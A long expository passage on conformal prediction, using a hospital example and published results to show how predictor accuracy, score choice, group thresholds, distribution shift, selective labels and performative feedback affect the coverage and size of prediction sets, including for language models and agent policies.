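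Language models can lose calibration after pretraining. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked models each question many times, grouped the answers by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining, were reliably calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated in either case.

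Dabah and Tirer recommend that users who want both accurate probabilities and small sets use two temperatures with the same network. Users fit one for calibration, to produce the probabilities they show people, and use the other to build the sets. They can choose the second to favour small sets or more even coverage across classes, using the data they already set aside for fitting the first.

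## What a more accurate predictor changes

Suppose the hospital's new network is more accurate than the old classifier, and the hospital again recomputes the threshold. By the rank argument, the sets still miss the true disease for about 10% of patients. The extra accuracy mostly makes the sets smaller, but it can also change which patients they miss.

### The same error rate with smaller sets

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two language models, Qwen and Jais, on multiple-choice medical questions. Coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings, which combined two models, two languages, raw or rescaled probabilities and three error levels. The size of the sets followed accuracy instead. These are the results for rescaled probabilities at 90% coverage:

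| Model and language | Average share of the options in a set | Sets containing every option |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 63% | 25% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 78% | 40% |
| Jais, English | 86% | 55% |
| Jais, Arabic | 89% | 67% |

Randomly chosen sets would need to include 90% of the options to reach the same coverage. The Arabic sets from Jais are therefore almost uninformative, although they meet the coverage target as well as the English sets from Qwen do. Because the questions differ between the two languages, comparing models within a language is more reliable than comparing them across languages.

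Accuracy is only a rough guide to set size, because accuracy depends only on a model's top answer. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared nine series of open language models on five tasks, with 10,000 six-option questions per task. Every model averaged more than 90% coverage across the tasks, but some of the more accurate models had larger sets than less accurate ones. The reported set sizes are averages over two conformal score functions, LAC and APS, and APS sets depend heavily on how a model spreads probability over the wrong answers.

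A more accurate image classifier can produce much larger prediction sets with one conformal method even when it produces smaller sets with another. Fillioux and colleagues compared a network trained on labelled ImageNet photographs with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. The ImageNet network was more accurate (76.1% against 72.0%), and its LAC sets were smaller, averaging 2.36 labels against 3.03 for CLIP. However, its APS sets averaged 38.75 labels, compared with 9.50 for CLIP.

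Zhang and Bates prove that if a predictor receives additional information and its new probabilities are the true ones, the average size of its LAC sets cannot increase, apart from an error term that shrinks as the calibration set grows. A predictor can be more accurate without meeting that condition.

### Empty sets

Once accuracy exceeds 1 − α, the sets must leave out some correct top predictions. Suppose the network's top disease is right for 96% of patients. If every set contained the top disease, coverage would be at least 96%. But without ties, average coverage is only 90.02%, so some sets must omit it. LAC always adds the top disease first, so a set without it is empty, and on average at least 5.98% of the sets are empty.

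For example, the 451st smallest score might fall from 0.85 with the old classifier to 0.30 with the network. A disease would then need a probability of at least 0.70 to enter a set. The set for the patient with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 used to contain two diseases and would now be empty.

Dabah and Tirer's ResNet50 for CIFAR-10 classifies 94.6% of the images correctly. At a 90% target, its LAC sets held 0.91 labels on average, so at least 9% of them were empty. Returning the top label for every image would have missed 5.4% of the images, while the conformal sets missed 10%. But the labels that remained in the sets were more reliable. If no set held more than one label, only about one image in 100 got a wrong label, and the other misses were empty sets.

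Whether this is a good trade depends on how the hospital handles empty sets. If it sends those patients to a specialist, an empty set serves as an abstention on an uncertain case. If the software just displays a blank list, doctors miss some diagnoses that the network had ranked first and that were correct. The hospital can avoid this by always including the top-ranked disease. Adding labels never lowers coverage, so the guarantee still holds, and coverage is at least as high as the network's accuracy.

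APS can also produce empty sets, but not necessarily for difficult patients. In the simple form of the score, the top label's score is its own probability, so even the top label is excluded when that probability exceeds the threshold. If the rule is applied literally, the patients about whom the network is most confident therefore get empty sets. The published version subtracts a random share of the label's probability, so its empty sets are partly due to chance.

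#### Asking for fewer errors

The hospital has to lower α to turn greater accuracy into fewer errors. With the 96% accurate network, lowering α from 10% to 4% would allow sets of about one disease each, as long as the network's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones reasonably well. Lowering α to 2% would require adding a second disease to some patients' sets.

A lower target also needs more calibration data for the same relative precision. With 500 patients, lowering α from 0.1 to 0.02 reduces the standard deviation of the miss rate only from 1.3 to 0.6 percentage points, and 0.6 points is almost a third of the new 2% target. The hospital should choose α before it looks at the calibration scores, or use one of the corrections for selection described earlier.

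### Which patients the sets miss

Keeping α at 10% can raise the miss rate for some patients. Suppose that 800 of every 1,000 patients are routine and 200 are complicated, and that the simple predictor's sets miss 10% of each group. The network is much better on routine patients, and its sets miss only 8 of them. The recomputed threshold still produces about 100 misses in total, so about 92 are in the complicated group.

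| | Routine patients missed | Complicated patients missed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple predictor | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Network, same α | 8 of 800 (1%) | 92 of 200 (46%) |

The network may well be better than the simple predictor on both groups, including complicated patients, but the fixed target requires a stricter cut-off, which mostly removes the network's low-confidence answers.

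#### Seventeen vision models

Fillioux and colleagues looked for differences of this kind in 17 large pretrained vision models. They left each model unchanged and trained a single linear layer on top of it for each data set. They computed thresholds for LAC, APS and RAPS from one part of the remaining images and tested the resulting prediction sets on the rest. The target coverage was 90% for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They measured set size and the coverage in the worst-covered class.

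The table shows five of the models on ImageNet. Each pair of figures gives the average number of labels per set and the coverage of the worst class. The F1 score is close to accuracy here.

| Model | F1 score | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B) | 72.0% | 3.03, 43.4% | 9.50, 55.6% | 3.73, 41.8% |
| VICReg (ResNet-50x2) | 75.7% | 3.08, 44.2% | 13.49, 54.9% | 3.89, 44.5% |
| DINOv2-B | 83.9% | 1.36, 41.4% | 7.50, 47.6% | 1.67, 48.9% |
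| LLaVa | 85.0% | 1.27, 42.4% | 3.83, 53.7% | 1.57, 50.6% |
| DINOv2-G | 86.7% | 1.18, 24.4% | 4.08, 45.8% | 1.44, 35.0% |

Three models picked for closer comparison, CLIP, VICReg and DINOv2-B, all covered 90% of the images. Under LAC, DINOv2-B had by far the smallest sets and the lowest worst-class coverage, at 41%, but the other two were only 2 or 3 points higher, which is weak evidence. DINOv2-G is a much clearer case. It was the most accurate of the 17 models and had the smallest LAC sets, but they contained the true label for only 24% of the images in its worst class. Across all 17 models, the correlation between F1 score and worst-class coverage under LAC is about −0.7. LLaVa, however, was accurate without doing so badly on its worst class.

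One reason is that a set with a single label contains the true class only when the network's first choice is correct. If a network usually mistakes one breed of dog for another, the true breed is often its second choice. A weaker network needs larger sets everywhere to reach 90% coverage, and these often include that second choice. With an average of 1.18 labels per set, coverage of a class is close to the network's accuracy on it.

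If each of 1,000 classes had 25 test images and a true coverage of 90%, the lowest observed coverage would typically be about two thirds. A result of 24% is far below that, so coverage does vary between classes, but small differences between models in worst-class coverage mean little.

APS gave the most even coverage across classes but produced larger prediction sets. Fillioux and colleagues conclude that RAPS benefits from a more accurate model, because its penalty on large sets does the most harm when the true label ranks low. Worst-class coverage on CIFAR-100 supports this, but on ImageNet the most accurate model had the lowest worst-class coverage with RAPS too.

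There is less evidence of this kind for language models. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* reports coverage of 91.3% where the model gave the true next token a probability above 0.5, and 88.1% where that probability was 0.1 or less. The paper concludes that the method does not systematically fail for particular types of input. That conclusion is too strong, because each group can mix subjects with very different coverage. Nobody can sort new inputs this way either, since the true token is unknown when the model makes its prediction.

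### Why no method can cover every kind of patient

Ideally, the sets would contain the true answer 90% of the time for every individual input. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) and *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) show that only useless sets can do this without assumptions about the distribution. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) states the result for numerical answers. If a method has conditional coverage of at least 1 − α at almost every input, whatever the distribution, then its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input whose exact value has zero probability of occurring.

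The proof relies on the fact that a finite sample cannot rule out an anomaly in a very small region. Take the intervals for length of stay and a patient with measurements x.

1. If the measurements are continuous, some neighbourhood of x contains only one patient in a million. A sample of 500 patients includes nobody from it with a probability of 99.95%.
2. Imagine a second population that is identical except inside this neighbourhood, where stays are spread evenly between zero and a million days.
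3. Samples from the two populations almost always look the same, so the method has to return the same interval at x for both.
4. In the second population, 90% coverage at x requires an average length of about 900,000 days. The choice of a million was arbitrary, so no finite length is enough.

By the same argument, when the list of labels is finite, each label must enter the set with probability at least 1 − α. With four diseases and α = 0.1, sets must therefore contain at least 3.6 diseases on average, which is what a score made of random noise would give. A better predictor does not help, because the guarantee would have to hold even in populations where that predictor fails near x. The argument does not apply to a characteristic such as sex or hospital ward, whose values recur in the sample.

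#### Covering every large group

Barber and colleagues therefore set a weaker requirement, which is coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. One simple way to meet it is to run the ordinary procedure at the stricter level αδ. With α = δ = 0.1, the sets then miss 1% of all patients, or 10 in 1,000. Even if all ten belong to the same group of 100, that group's miss rate is only 10%.

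Using 99% intervals guarantees 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. "The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference" proves that no distribution-free method can do essentially better when the inputs have a continuous distribution. If the errors are normal with the same spread for everyone, 99% intervals are 57% wider than 90% intervals, and the difference is larger with heavier tails. A more accurate predictor makes both intervals narrower, but covering every such group still requires the extra width.

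#### Bounds on the number of badly covered patients

It is still possible to limit how many inputs have poor coverage. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, proves that for any predictor and any δ between 0 and 1, at least a share 1 − δ of inputs have a conditional coverage of at least

1 − α/δ.

Markov's inequality implies that if the average miss probability is at most α, at least a fraction 1 − δ of patients have a miss probability of at most α/δ. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, at least 80% of patients have coverage of 50% or more, because if more than a fifth had a miss probability above one half, the average would exceed 10%. The bound is consistent with the impossibility theorem because it doesn't identify the badly covered patients and is trivial when δ is no larger than α, where α/δ is at least 1.

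Colombo's second bound uses V, the variance of conditional coverage across inputs. The share 1 − δ then has coverage of at least

1 − α − √( V(1 − δ)/δ ).

If nothing is known about the predictor, the second bound has to use the largest possible variance, α(1 − α), and is then never better than the first bound when either is informative. The predictor can improve the second bound by making coverage more even across inputs. With α = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and V = 0.007, the variance Colombo estimated for the basic conformal method on CIFAR-10, the second bound gives coverage of at least 70% for nine inputs in ten, compared with 50% under the first.

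V is hard to estimate in practice. Colombo estimates coverage at each input from a few of its nearest neighbours. With eight neighbours, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.006 even if coverage were 95% everywhere, so most of the estimated 0.007 may be noise. This noise makes the calculated bound too cautious, and such estimates can hardly be used to distinguish one predictor from another.

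### When a good predictor does improve the guarantee

The impossibility proof depends on populations that change abruptly in a tiny region. If the distribution of answers varies smoothly with the input, a large enough sample makes it possible to estimate that distribution near every input. Lei and Wasserman use this to construct prediction bands that keep marginal coverage for every sample size and approach conditional coverage as the sample grows. *Flexible distribution-free conditional predictive bands using density estimators* (2019) obtains a similar result by estimating the whole distribution of the answer for each input.

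Conditional coverage then depends on the quality of the model, but a good point prediction is not enough. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, study intervals based on the absolute error. Suppose that the predictor settles down to some function m(x) as its training data grow, while the true average answer is μ(x) and the noise is ε. Under mild conditions on the noise, conditional coverage converges to

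P( |μ(x) + ε − m(x)| ≤ q | x ),

where q is the limit of the threshold. This can differ from 1 − α for two reasons. The predictor may converge to the wrong function, as a linear model does when the true relation is curved, or the noise may vary between inputs.

The second problem remains even with a perfect prediction of the average. Suppose the hospital knows every patient's expected stay exactly, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of one day for half the patients and three days for the other half. A single margin of about 3.85 days covers 90% of patients overall, but almost 100% of the first half and 80% of the second. More data would not change this. If the predictor also estimates the spread correctly and the score divides the error by that estimate, the margins become 1.6 and 4.9 days. Coverage is then 90% in both halves, and the average margin falls to 3.3 days.

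For classifiers, the choice of score matters in the same way. LAC has uneven coverage across patients even when the predicted probabilities are perfect. Suppose a patient's true disease probabilities are 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.15, the LAC set contains the first two diseases, so coverage is 85% for patients like this one. For patients whose top disease has a true probability of 0.97, the set contains only that disease and coverage is 97%.

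The randomised version of APS gives each disease a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 whose length equals the disease's predicted probability. The score is a random point on the true disease's stretch. If the probabilities are correct, this point is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 for every patient, so one threshold gives everybody the same coverage. As a network's probabilities approach the true ones, APS therefore approaches conditional coverage.

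This guarantee is weaker than marginal coverage because it holds only in the limit and relies on assumptions that the hospital cannot fully check. High accuracy does not establish those assumptions, since a classifier can always rank the right disease first and still give it the wrong probability.

#### Looking for the patients the sets miss

The hospital can at least look for uneven coverage. Zhou and colleagues apply the finished system to labelled patients it has not used, record whether each set contained the true answer, and train a second model to predict that outcome from patient characteristics. They add up the predicted shortfalls below 1 − α separately from the excesses above it, because a shortfall is a safety problem, while an excess only makes the sets larger than necessary. They recommend setting aside half of all the data for this step and averaging over five random splits.

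The same measure can help choose between predictors that all have 90% marginal coverage. It is an estimate and offers no guarantee. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that conditional coverage can be as hard to learn as the full distribution of the answers. The method is most useful for finding groups of patients who need their own threshold.

### Separate thresholds for chosen groups

Conformal prediction can guarantee coverage within each group with any predictor, provided the groups are chosen in advance. For example, the hospital can compute a separate threshold for each ward from that ward's calibration patients and apply it to new patients in the same ward. Within a ward, a new patient is exchangeable with the calibration patients, so the rank argument applies and coverage is at least 90% in every ward. If the network predicts poorly for one ward, that ward's threshold rises and its prediction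 sets become larger.

Such thresholds also address differences in a language model's answers between exam subjects. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) found that, with every model tested, coverage fell well below 90% for some pairs of subjects when the calibration questions came from one and the test questions from the other.

The groups can also be defined by the true answer, even though it is unknown for a new patient. Vovk's method computes one threshold per disease, using the calibration patients who have that disease. A new patient's prediction set includes every disease whose score is no higher than that disease's threshold. If the patient has disease B, only B's threshold affects whether the set includes B, and the rank argument applies to the patients with B. Coverage is therefore at least 90% for each disease.

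In Eniolade's kidney study, this would have protected the healthy patients, of whom the logistic regression sets covered only 48%. But only about 22 of the 60 calibration patients were healthy, so coverage of healthy patients would vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of almost 6 percentage points.

#### The cost in labels

Every group needs enough calibration examples of its own, with a minimum of nine at α = 0.1. The table extends the earlier figures for whole calibration sets to smaller groups.

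| Calibration examples in the group | Average coverage | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 8.3 points |
| 25 | 92.3% | 5.1 points |
| 100 | 90.1% | 3.0 points |
| 500 | 90.0% | 1.3 points |

If a disease affects 5% of patients, a random calibration set of 500 patients contains about 25 who have it. To get 500 with the disease, a hospital would need to label about 10,000 random patients. It can avoid most of this labeling by sampling patients with the disease directly, because exchangeability only has to hold within each group.

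Because each class needs its own labelled examples, a classifier with 1,000 classes needs at least 9,000 in total, and about 100,000 for coverage in each class to have a standard deviation of 3 points. Any class with fewer than nine examples has an infinite threshold, so its label enters every prediction set. If 100 classes are that rare, every set contains at least those 100 labels. A more accurate predictor can exclude more of the other labels, but it cannot remove these.

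#### Overlapping groups

A patient may belong to several groups, such as women, people over 70 and people with diabetes. Barber and colleagues compute a slightly stricter threshold for each group and use the largest one that applies to the patient, so the interval is wide enough for all of the patient's groups. The guarantee holds for any predictor and any collection of groups, but the intervals become very wide if the collection is too rich.

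They measure richness by the VC dimension, the largest number of patients that the groups can divide in every possible way. If each group consists of all patients within some distance of a point, and there are d characteristics, the VC dimension is d + 1. The intervals are nearly as narrow as this approach allows if the VC dimension is small compared with

δn / (ln n)²,

where n is the number of calibration patients and δ the smallest group share that has to be covered. For δ = 0.1, this expression is only 1.3 with 500 patients and about 75 with 100,000. Twenty-four characteristics, as in the kidney study, give a VC dimension of 25. At the other extreme, with a VC dimension of at least 2n + 2, a guarantee that holds for all exchangeable data is no better than running the ordinary procedure at level αδ.

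Later methods avoid taking the largest threshold. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Gibbs and colleagues that fits the threshold as a function of group membership, which gives a finite-sample guarantee for overlapping groups. Bao and colleagues' own method also changes the shape of the prediction set, which helps when the answer consists of several numbers. It can also aim for equal coverage across groups whose membership is known for the calibration patients but not for new ones, as may happen with ethnicity. But it replaces the exact guarantee with a bound on the average squared coverage error, which shrinks as the calibration set grows.

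## When the data change along with the predictor

A recomputed threshold protects future patients only if they are exchangeable with the calibration patients. If the new patients differ from the old ones, the predictor matters again, because the way it uses the inputs determines whether the scores also differ. At the second hospital in Eniolade's kidney study, coverage fell to 25% or less with all five classifiers, but a shift can also reduce coverage with one predictor and not with another.

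### How much coverage a change can cost

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2023) bounds the loss of coverage by a total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

Let Z be the list of n calibration examples followed by the new one, and let Zⁱ be the same list after the new example and the i-th calibration example have traded places. Let R(Z) and R(Zⁱ) be the corresponding lists of scores. The user gives each calibration example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen without looking at the data, and computes the threshold from the weighted scores. Then

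coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢ · d(R(Z), R(Zⁱ)), with w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1),

where d is the total-variation distance. The ordinary conformal procedure is the case in which every weight is 1. For that case, the proof is a small extension of the rank argument:

1. Call a score too high if it exceeds the k-th smallest of all n + 1 scores. In any list, at most a share α of the positions can hold such a score.
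2. The set misses the new answer exactly when the last score in R(Z) is too high. Trading places moves that score to position i, so this is the same event as the i-th score in R(Zⁱ) being too high.
3. The i-th score in R(Z) is too high with almost the same probability. The two probabilities differ by at most d(R(Z), R(Zⁱ)).
4. Averaging over all n + 1 positions gives a miss rate of at most α plus the average distance.

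When the data are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the usual guarantee holds. Barber and colleagues also prove a matching upper bound, so a small change in the scores can cause only a small error in either direction. Without further assumptions, nobody can know in advance whether coverage will rise or fall.

The bound is simpler if the examples are independent and the data change once, between calibration and use. Coverage then falls by at most the distance between the score distributions of the old and new patients. The patients' full records may differ far more than their scores do. Barber and colleagues point out that this is especially likely when the change affects variables the predictor ignores.

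### One blood test, two predictors

Suppose a patient's length of stay depends on age, a blood test and chance. The variation due to the test has a standard deviation of 4 days and the variation due to chance has one of 3 days, both normally distributed. A simple predictor uses only age, so its errors have a standard deviation of 5 days and its 90% intervals need a margin of 8.2 days. A complex predictor also uses the test, which reduces the standard deviation of its errors to 3 days and the margin to 4.9 days.

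Consider two changes. In the first, the laboratory buys a machine that reads too high, which raises every prediction of the complex predictor by 4 days. In the second, the laboratory keeps its old machine but the patients are sicker, so their true test results rise and they stay 4 days longer.

| Change | Predictor | Distance between scores | Guaranteed coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
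| New machine | Simple | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| New machine | Complex | 0.33 | 57% | 62% |
| Sicker patients | Simple | 0.14 | 76% | 79% |
| Sicker patients | Complex | 0 | 90% | 90% |

The new machine does not affect the simple predictor, which does not use the test result. With sicker patients, the complex predictor does better because it uses the higher test results and the simple one does not. A bound based on the full records would be the same for both predictors, guaranteeing about 30% coverage with the new machine and about 52% with sicker patients.

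A hospital that switches from the simple predictor to the complex one therefore gets intervals that are 40% narrower, but it also depends on the laboratory in a new way. It cannot detect that dependence using calibration data from before the change, because both predictors cover 90% of those patients.

### Language models that hear other answers

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found a similar difference between language models. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge (science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). In the first round, each model answered alone. In the second, it saw the same question with an invented conversation in which other models had already answered. Hu and Su computed LAC thresholds from first-round scores and averaged the results over 2,000 random splits.

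With one threshold for all four models and a target of 90%, coverage was 90.0% in the first round. It fell to 73.9% when the other speakers all gave the same wrong answer and rose to about 94% when they disagreed or all gave the right answer. In one run, the wrong answers removed the correct option from the set in 19.8% of cases and added it in 3.2%, so coverage fell by 16.6 percentage points.

The shared threshold admitted any option with a probability of at least 0.04%. It was this loose because three of the models often gave the correct answer almost no probability. Llama rarely did, so it covered 99.3% of the questions even under pressure and appeared unaffected. Qwen covered only 34%. Hu and Su then gave each model its own threshold.

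| Model | Average probability of the correct answer, alone | Lowest probability admitted | Coverage with unanimous wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 9 billion | 0.74 | 0.05% | 90% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.63 | 0.003% | 74% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.56 | 1.3% | 72% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.75 | 0.01% | 61% |

With separate thresholds, Llama no longer appeared unaffected and Qwen did better, but three of the four models still fell well short of the target. At a target of 95%, however, separate thresholds brought Qwen back to about 90% and Mistral to about 88%, so most of the shortfall at that level came from sharing a threshold.

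Gemma and Qwen were about equally confident when they answered alone, but the wrong answers lowered the average probability of the correct option by 0.15 for Gemma and 0.75 for Qwen. A larger Qwen model with 32 billion parameters was the most confident in the first round, but its coverage fell to 63%. Neither confidence nor accuracy in the first round reliably predicted which models would lose coverage. How often a model abandoned its answer under pressure predicted this better, and a user can measure that before choosing a model. Hu and Su did not test current frontier models, where the drops may differ in size.

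Calibrating on second-round scores restored 90.0% coverage for a combination of the four models, but the average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. Calibrating this way also requires knowing in advance what the other speakers will say.

### When the old system decided which labels exist

The changes in these examples had outside causes, but replacing a predictor can also change the data directly, starting with which cases have labels.

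*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to illustrate the problem of selective labels. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have reoffended on release. A hospital has the same problem if it orders a confirmatory test only for patients the old classifier flagged.

Suppose the old classifier flagged 600 of every 1,000 patients. The hospital recomputes the new network's threshold from these patients, and the prediction sets miss the true disease for 10% of them, or 60. The sets could miss it for anywhere from 0 to 400 of the other 400, so overall coverage lies between 54% and 94%. More labels from flagged patients would not narrow this range. The hospital may not have needed labels for unflagged patients when it used the old classifier, but the new network may flag patients that the old one did not.

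*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which no number of records is enough to tell which of two predictors is better. Only a quarter of the population has observed labels, half of them 0 and half 1. One predictor always outputs 0 and the other always outputs 1, so each is wrong on half of the observed labels. If all the hidden labels are 0, the first predictor is wrong for 12.5% of the population and the second for 87.5%. If they are all 1, the figures are reversed.

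An assumption about the hidden cases narrows the range. Mansouri assumes a limit on how far the odds of an outcome can differ between hidden and observed cases with the same recorded characteristics. In the hospital example, one could assume that the odds of a miss are at most twice as high for unlabelled patients as for labelled ones, though the factor of two has to come from outside the data. The miss rate for unlabelled patients is then at most 18.2%, and overall coverage is at least 86.7%.

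A stronger assumption is that labels are missing at random, meaning that labelled and unlabelled patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same distribution of outcomes. *Multiply Robust Conformal Risk Control with Coarsened Data* (2025) constructs prediction sets under this assumption, which fails if the earlier decision-maker knew something the records omit. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of a judge who observes more in court than the algorithm receives. A doctor who orders a test because a patient looks unwell creates the same problem.

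Even with complete records, the old system must have given every kind of patient some chance of a label. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) calibrates on past cases in which the recorded action matches the one the new policy would take, and weights them according to the old policy's probabilities. If the old classifier used a strict cut-off, patients below it had no chance of a test, so no weighting of the tested patients can represent them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example of the extreme case, in which every accepted case has the same input and the same label.

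The hospital can avoid this by testing a random share of the patients whom the classifier did not flag. If it tests 5% of them, each tested patient counts 20 times in the calibration. Choosing which labels to recover, rather than sampling them at random, can save effort. In Mansouri's experiments with loan records, recovering about 16% of the hidden labels removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity about large losses when the method selected the labels, compared with 16% under random selection.

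Sometimes the label is seen only if the prediction set contains it. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, consider a search tool whose user can point out the right document only if it is among the results. After a miss, the operator knows that the right document scored above the threshold but not how far above, so it is easier to start with large sets and shrink them than to start with small ones. Ge and colleagues assume independent data. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) drops that assumption.

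Filters for suspicious emails have a milder version of the problem. Bista and colleagues note that emails confirmed as legitimate come from automatic clearance, analysts' reviews or customers' reports, so they are not a random sample of legitimate email. To reduce the bias, they match the calibration and test emails on features such as whether full headers are available.

### When people respond to the predictions

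Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the data it is meant to predict. Applicants may change their finances to get a better score from a credit model, and nurses may give extra care to patients with a long predicted stay, who then leave earlier. People react differently to a new predictor, but its calibration data were collected while they were reacting to the old one.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, prove a bound for this case. If the user computes a new predictor's threshold from its own scores, but on data gathered under the old predictor, coverage is at least

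1 − α − d(D_new, D_old),

where D_new and D_old are the distributions of the data that arise under each predictor.

Their lending example shows how to estimate the distance. A bank lends to everyone whose credit score is above a cut-off between 0 and 1, and receiving a loan changes a person's probability of default by up to 20 percentage points. If the bank lowers the cut-off by 0.1 and at most 20% of applicants have scores between the old and new cut-offs, the distance is at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A 90% target then guarantees at least 86%.

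The bank can also retrain and redeploy until the predictor and the data stop changing each other. Mahrous and Di Pietro call this point the equilibrium. Let L be the largest change in the data, in total-variation distance, per unit of change in the predictor. If the bank stops within a distance ε of the equilibrium and then calibrates on fresh data, coverage at the equilibrium is at least 1 − α − Lε. In the lending example L is 0.4, so with ε = 0.05 coverage is at most 2 percentage points below 1 − α.

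Feedback makes the equilibrium harder to find because it magnifies small differences between environments. In the construction behind the lower bound, two environments that differ by δ under the same predictor have equilibria δ/(1 − L) apart. The data needed for a given precision therefore grow in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.5 requires 4 times as much data as L = 0, and L = 0.9 requires 100 times as much.

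When L is at least 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that any method that guarantees coverage at equilibrium in every such environment must sometimes return the full set of labels. In their proof, the labels follow the deployed predictor almost exactly, with a tiny upward push in one environment and a tiny downward push in the other. Repeated retraining leads to nearly all ones in the first and nearly all zeros in the second, but a finite sample is not enough to distinguish the two environments. This is a worst case, and a particular system with strong feedback may still be manageable. The value of L depends on how one measures the distance between predictors, so users can rarely calculate it.

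#### Loosening the threshold step by step

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, keep the predictor fixed and study reactions to its threshold. In their credit example, the system automatically approves applicants whose predicted risk is at most 1 − λ and sends the rest to a person. The loss counts bad borrowers whom it approved automatically. The procedure starts at λ = 1, where the loss is zero, and repeats three steps:

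1. Deploy the current λ and collect new data under it.
2. For each smaller λ, add up the average loss on these data, a margin for sampling error, and τ times the proposed reduction in λ.
3. Move to the smallest λ for which the sum is at most α, and stop once the steps become small.

The last term in the sum allows for people's reactions to the looser rule. With α = 0.3, a sampling margin of 0.03 and τ = 1.4, a move from 1.0 to 0.9 requires an average loss of at most 0.30 − 0.03 − 0.14 = 0.13. After the move, the bank has data on the new reactions and can take another step.

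If τ is at least as large as the true sensitivity of the losses, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold the bank deploys meets the target. The user has to choose τ from knowledge of the problem. In a test on real credit records with simulated reactions, each applicant could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 if that was enough for approval. The sensitivity was at most 1.38, and the procedure kept the risk below 30% for values of τ above 1.38 and for some below it.

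The right τ depends on the predictor as well as on the applicants. If a new credit model relies more on details that applicants can easily change, a τ that was safe for the old model may be too small. The bank would then have to return to the safe end and start again.

### When a new policy creates its own test cases

An agent outputs actions, which determine the cases on which people judge it. Its policy gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Records from a cautious old policy contain few of the actions that a bolder new one would take.

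*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of a safe policy to decide how far a new one may depart from it. The method caps the new policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's probability, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This yields the safe policy when β is very small and the unrestricted new policy when β is very large.

Suppose an agent can take three actions, and the user accepts a failure rate of 10%.

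| Action | Failure rate | Safe policy | New policy | New policy with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| B | 5% | 25% | 30% | 60% |
| C | 30% | 5% | 60% | 20% |
| Overall failure rate | | 4.2% | 19.7% | 9.4% |

The agent has no access to the failure rates, but it has the probabilities in the other columns, so it can estimate the last column's failure rate from the safe policy's records. Each record of action C gets a weight of 20/5 = 4, and each record of action A gets a weight of 20/70 = 0.29. Starting from a small β, the method raises the cap until the weighted estimate, plus an allowance for the next case, exceeds the target. With unlimited data it would stop at β = 2.3. With 500 records, the estimate for action C, the riskiest, rests on only about 25 cases.

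Losses need not fall steadily as β changes, so the guarantee has a stability term, like the one for losses that are not monotone. If losses lie between 0 and B, the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration case replaces another. For B = 1, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 11.8%.

The method assumes that the starting policy meets the target, that the agent can calculate the probabilities under both policies, and that the situations it faces stay the same. The second condition fails for a hosted model that does not expose its probabilities, and the third may fail if the agent's actions change what users ask next. The guarantee also requires exact weights, which take too long to compute, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them in their experiments.

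In one experiment, an algorithm chose which examples to label for a regression model, and some choices broke a constraint. The method kept violations within a 20% limit on three data sets while the model's error fell. In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated molecular design problem. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals eventually rose above 80%. Limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer trials, but they would be too loose to count as safe in a hospital.

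A third experiment, which did not change any policy, used a related method for losses that are not monotone. The method removed doubtful claims from a language model's answers to medical questions. The share of false claims stayed within the target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

### Weighting the calibration data

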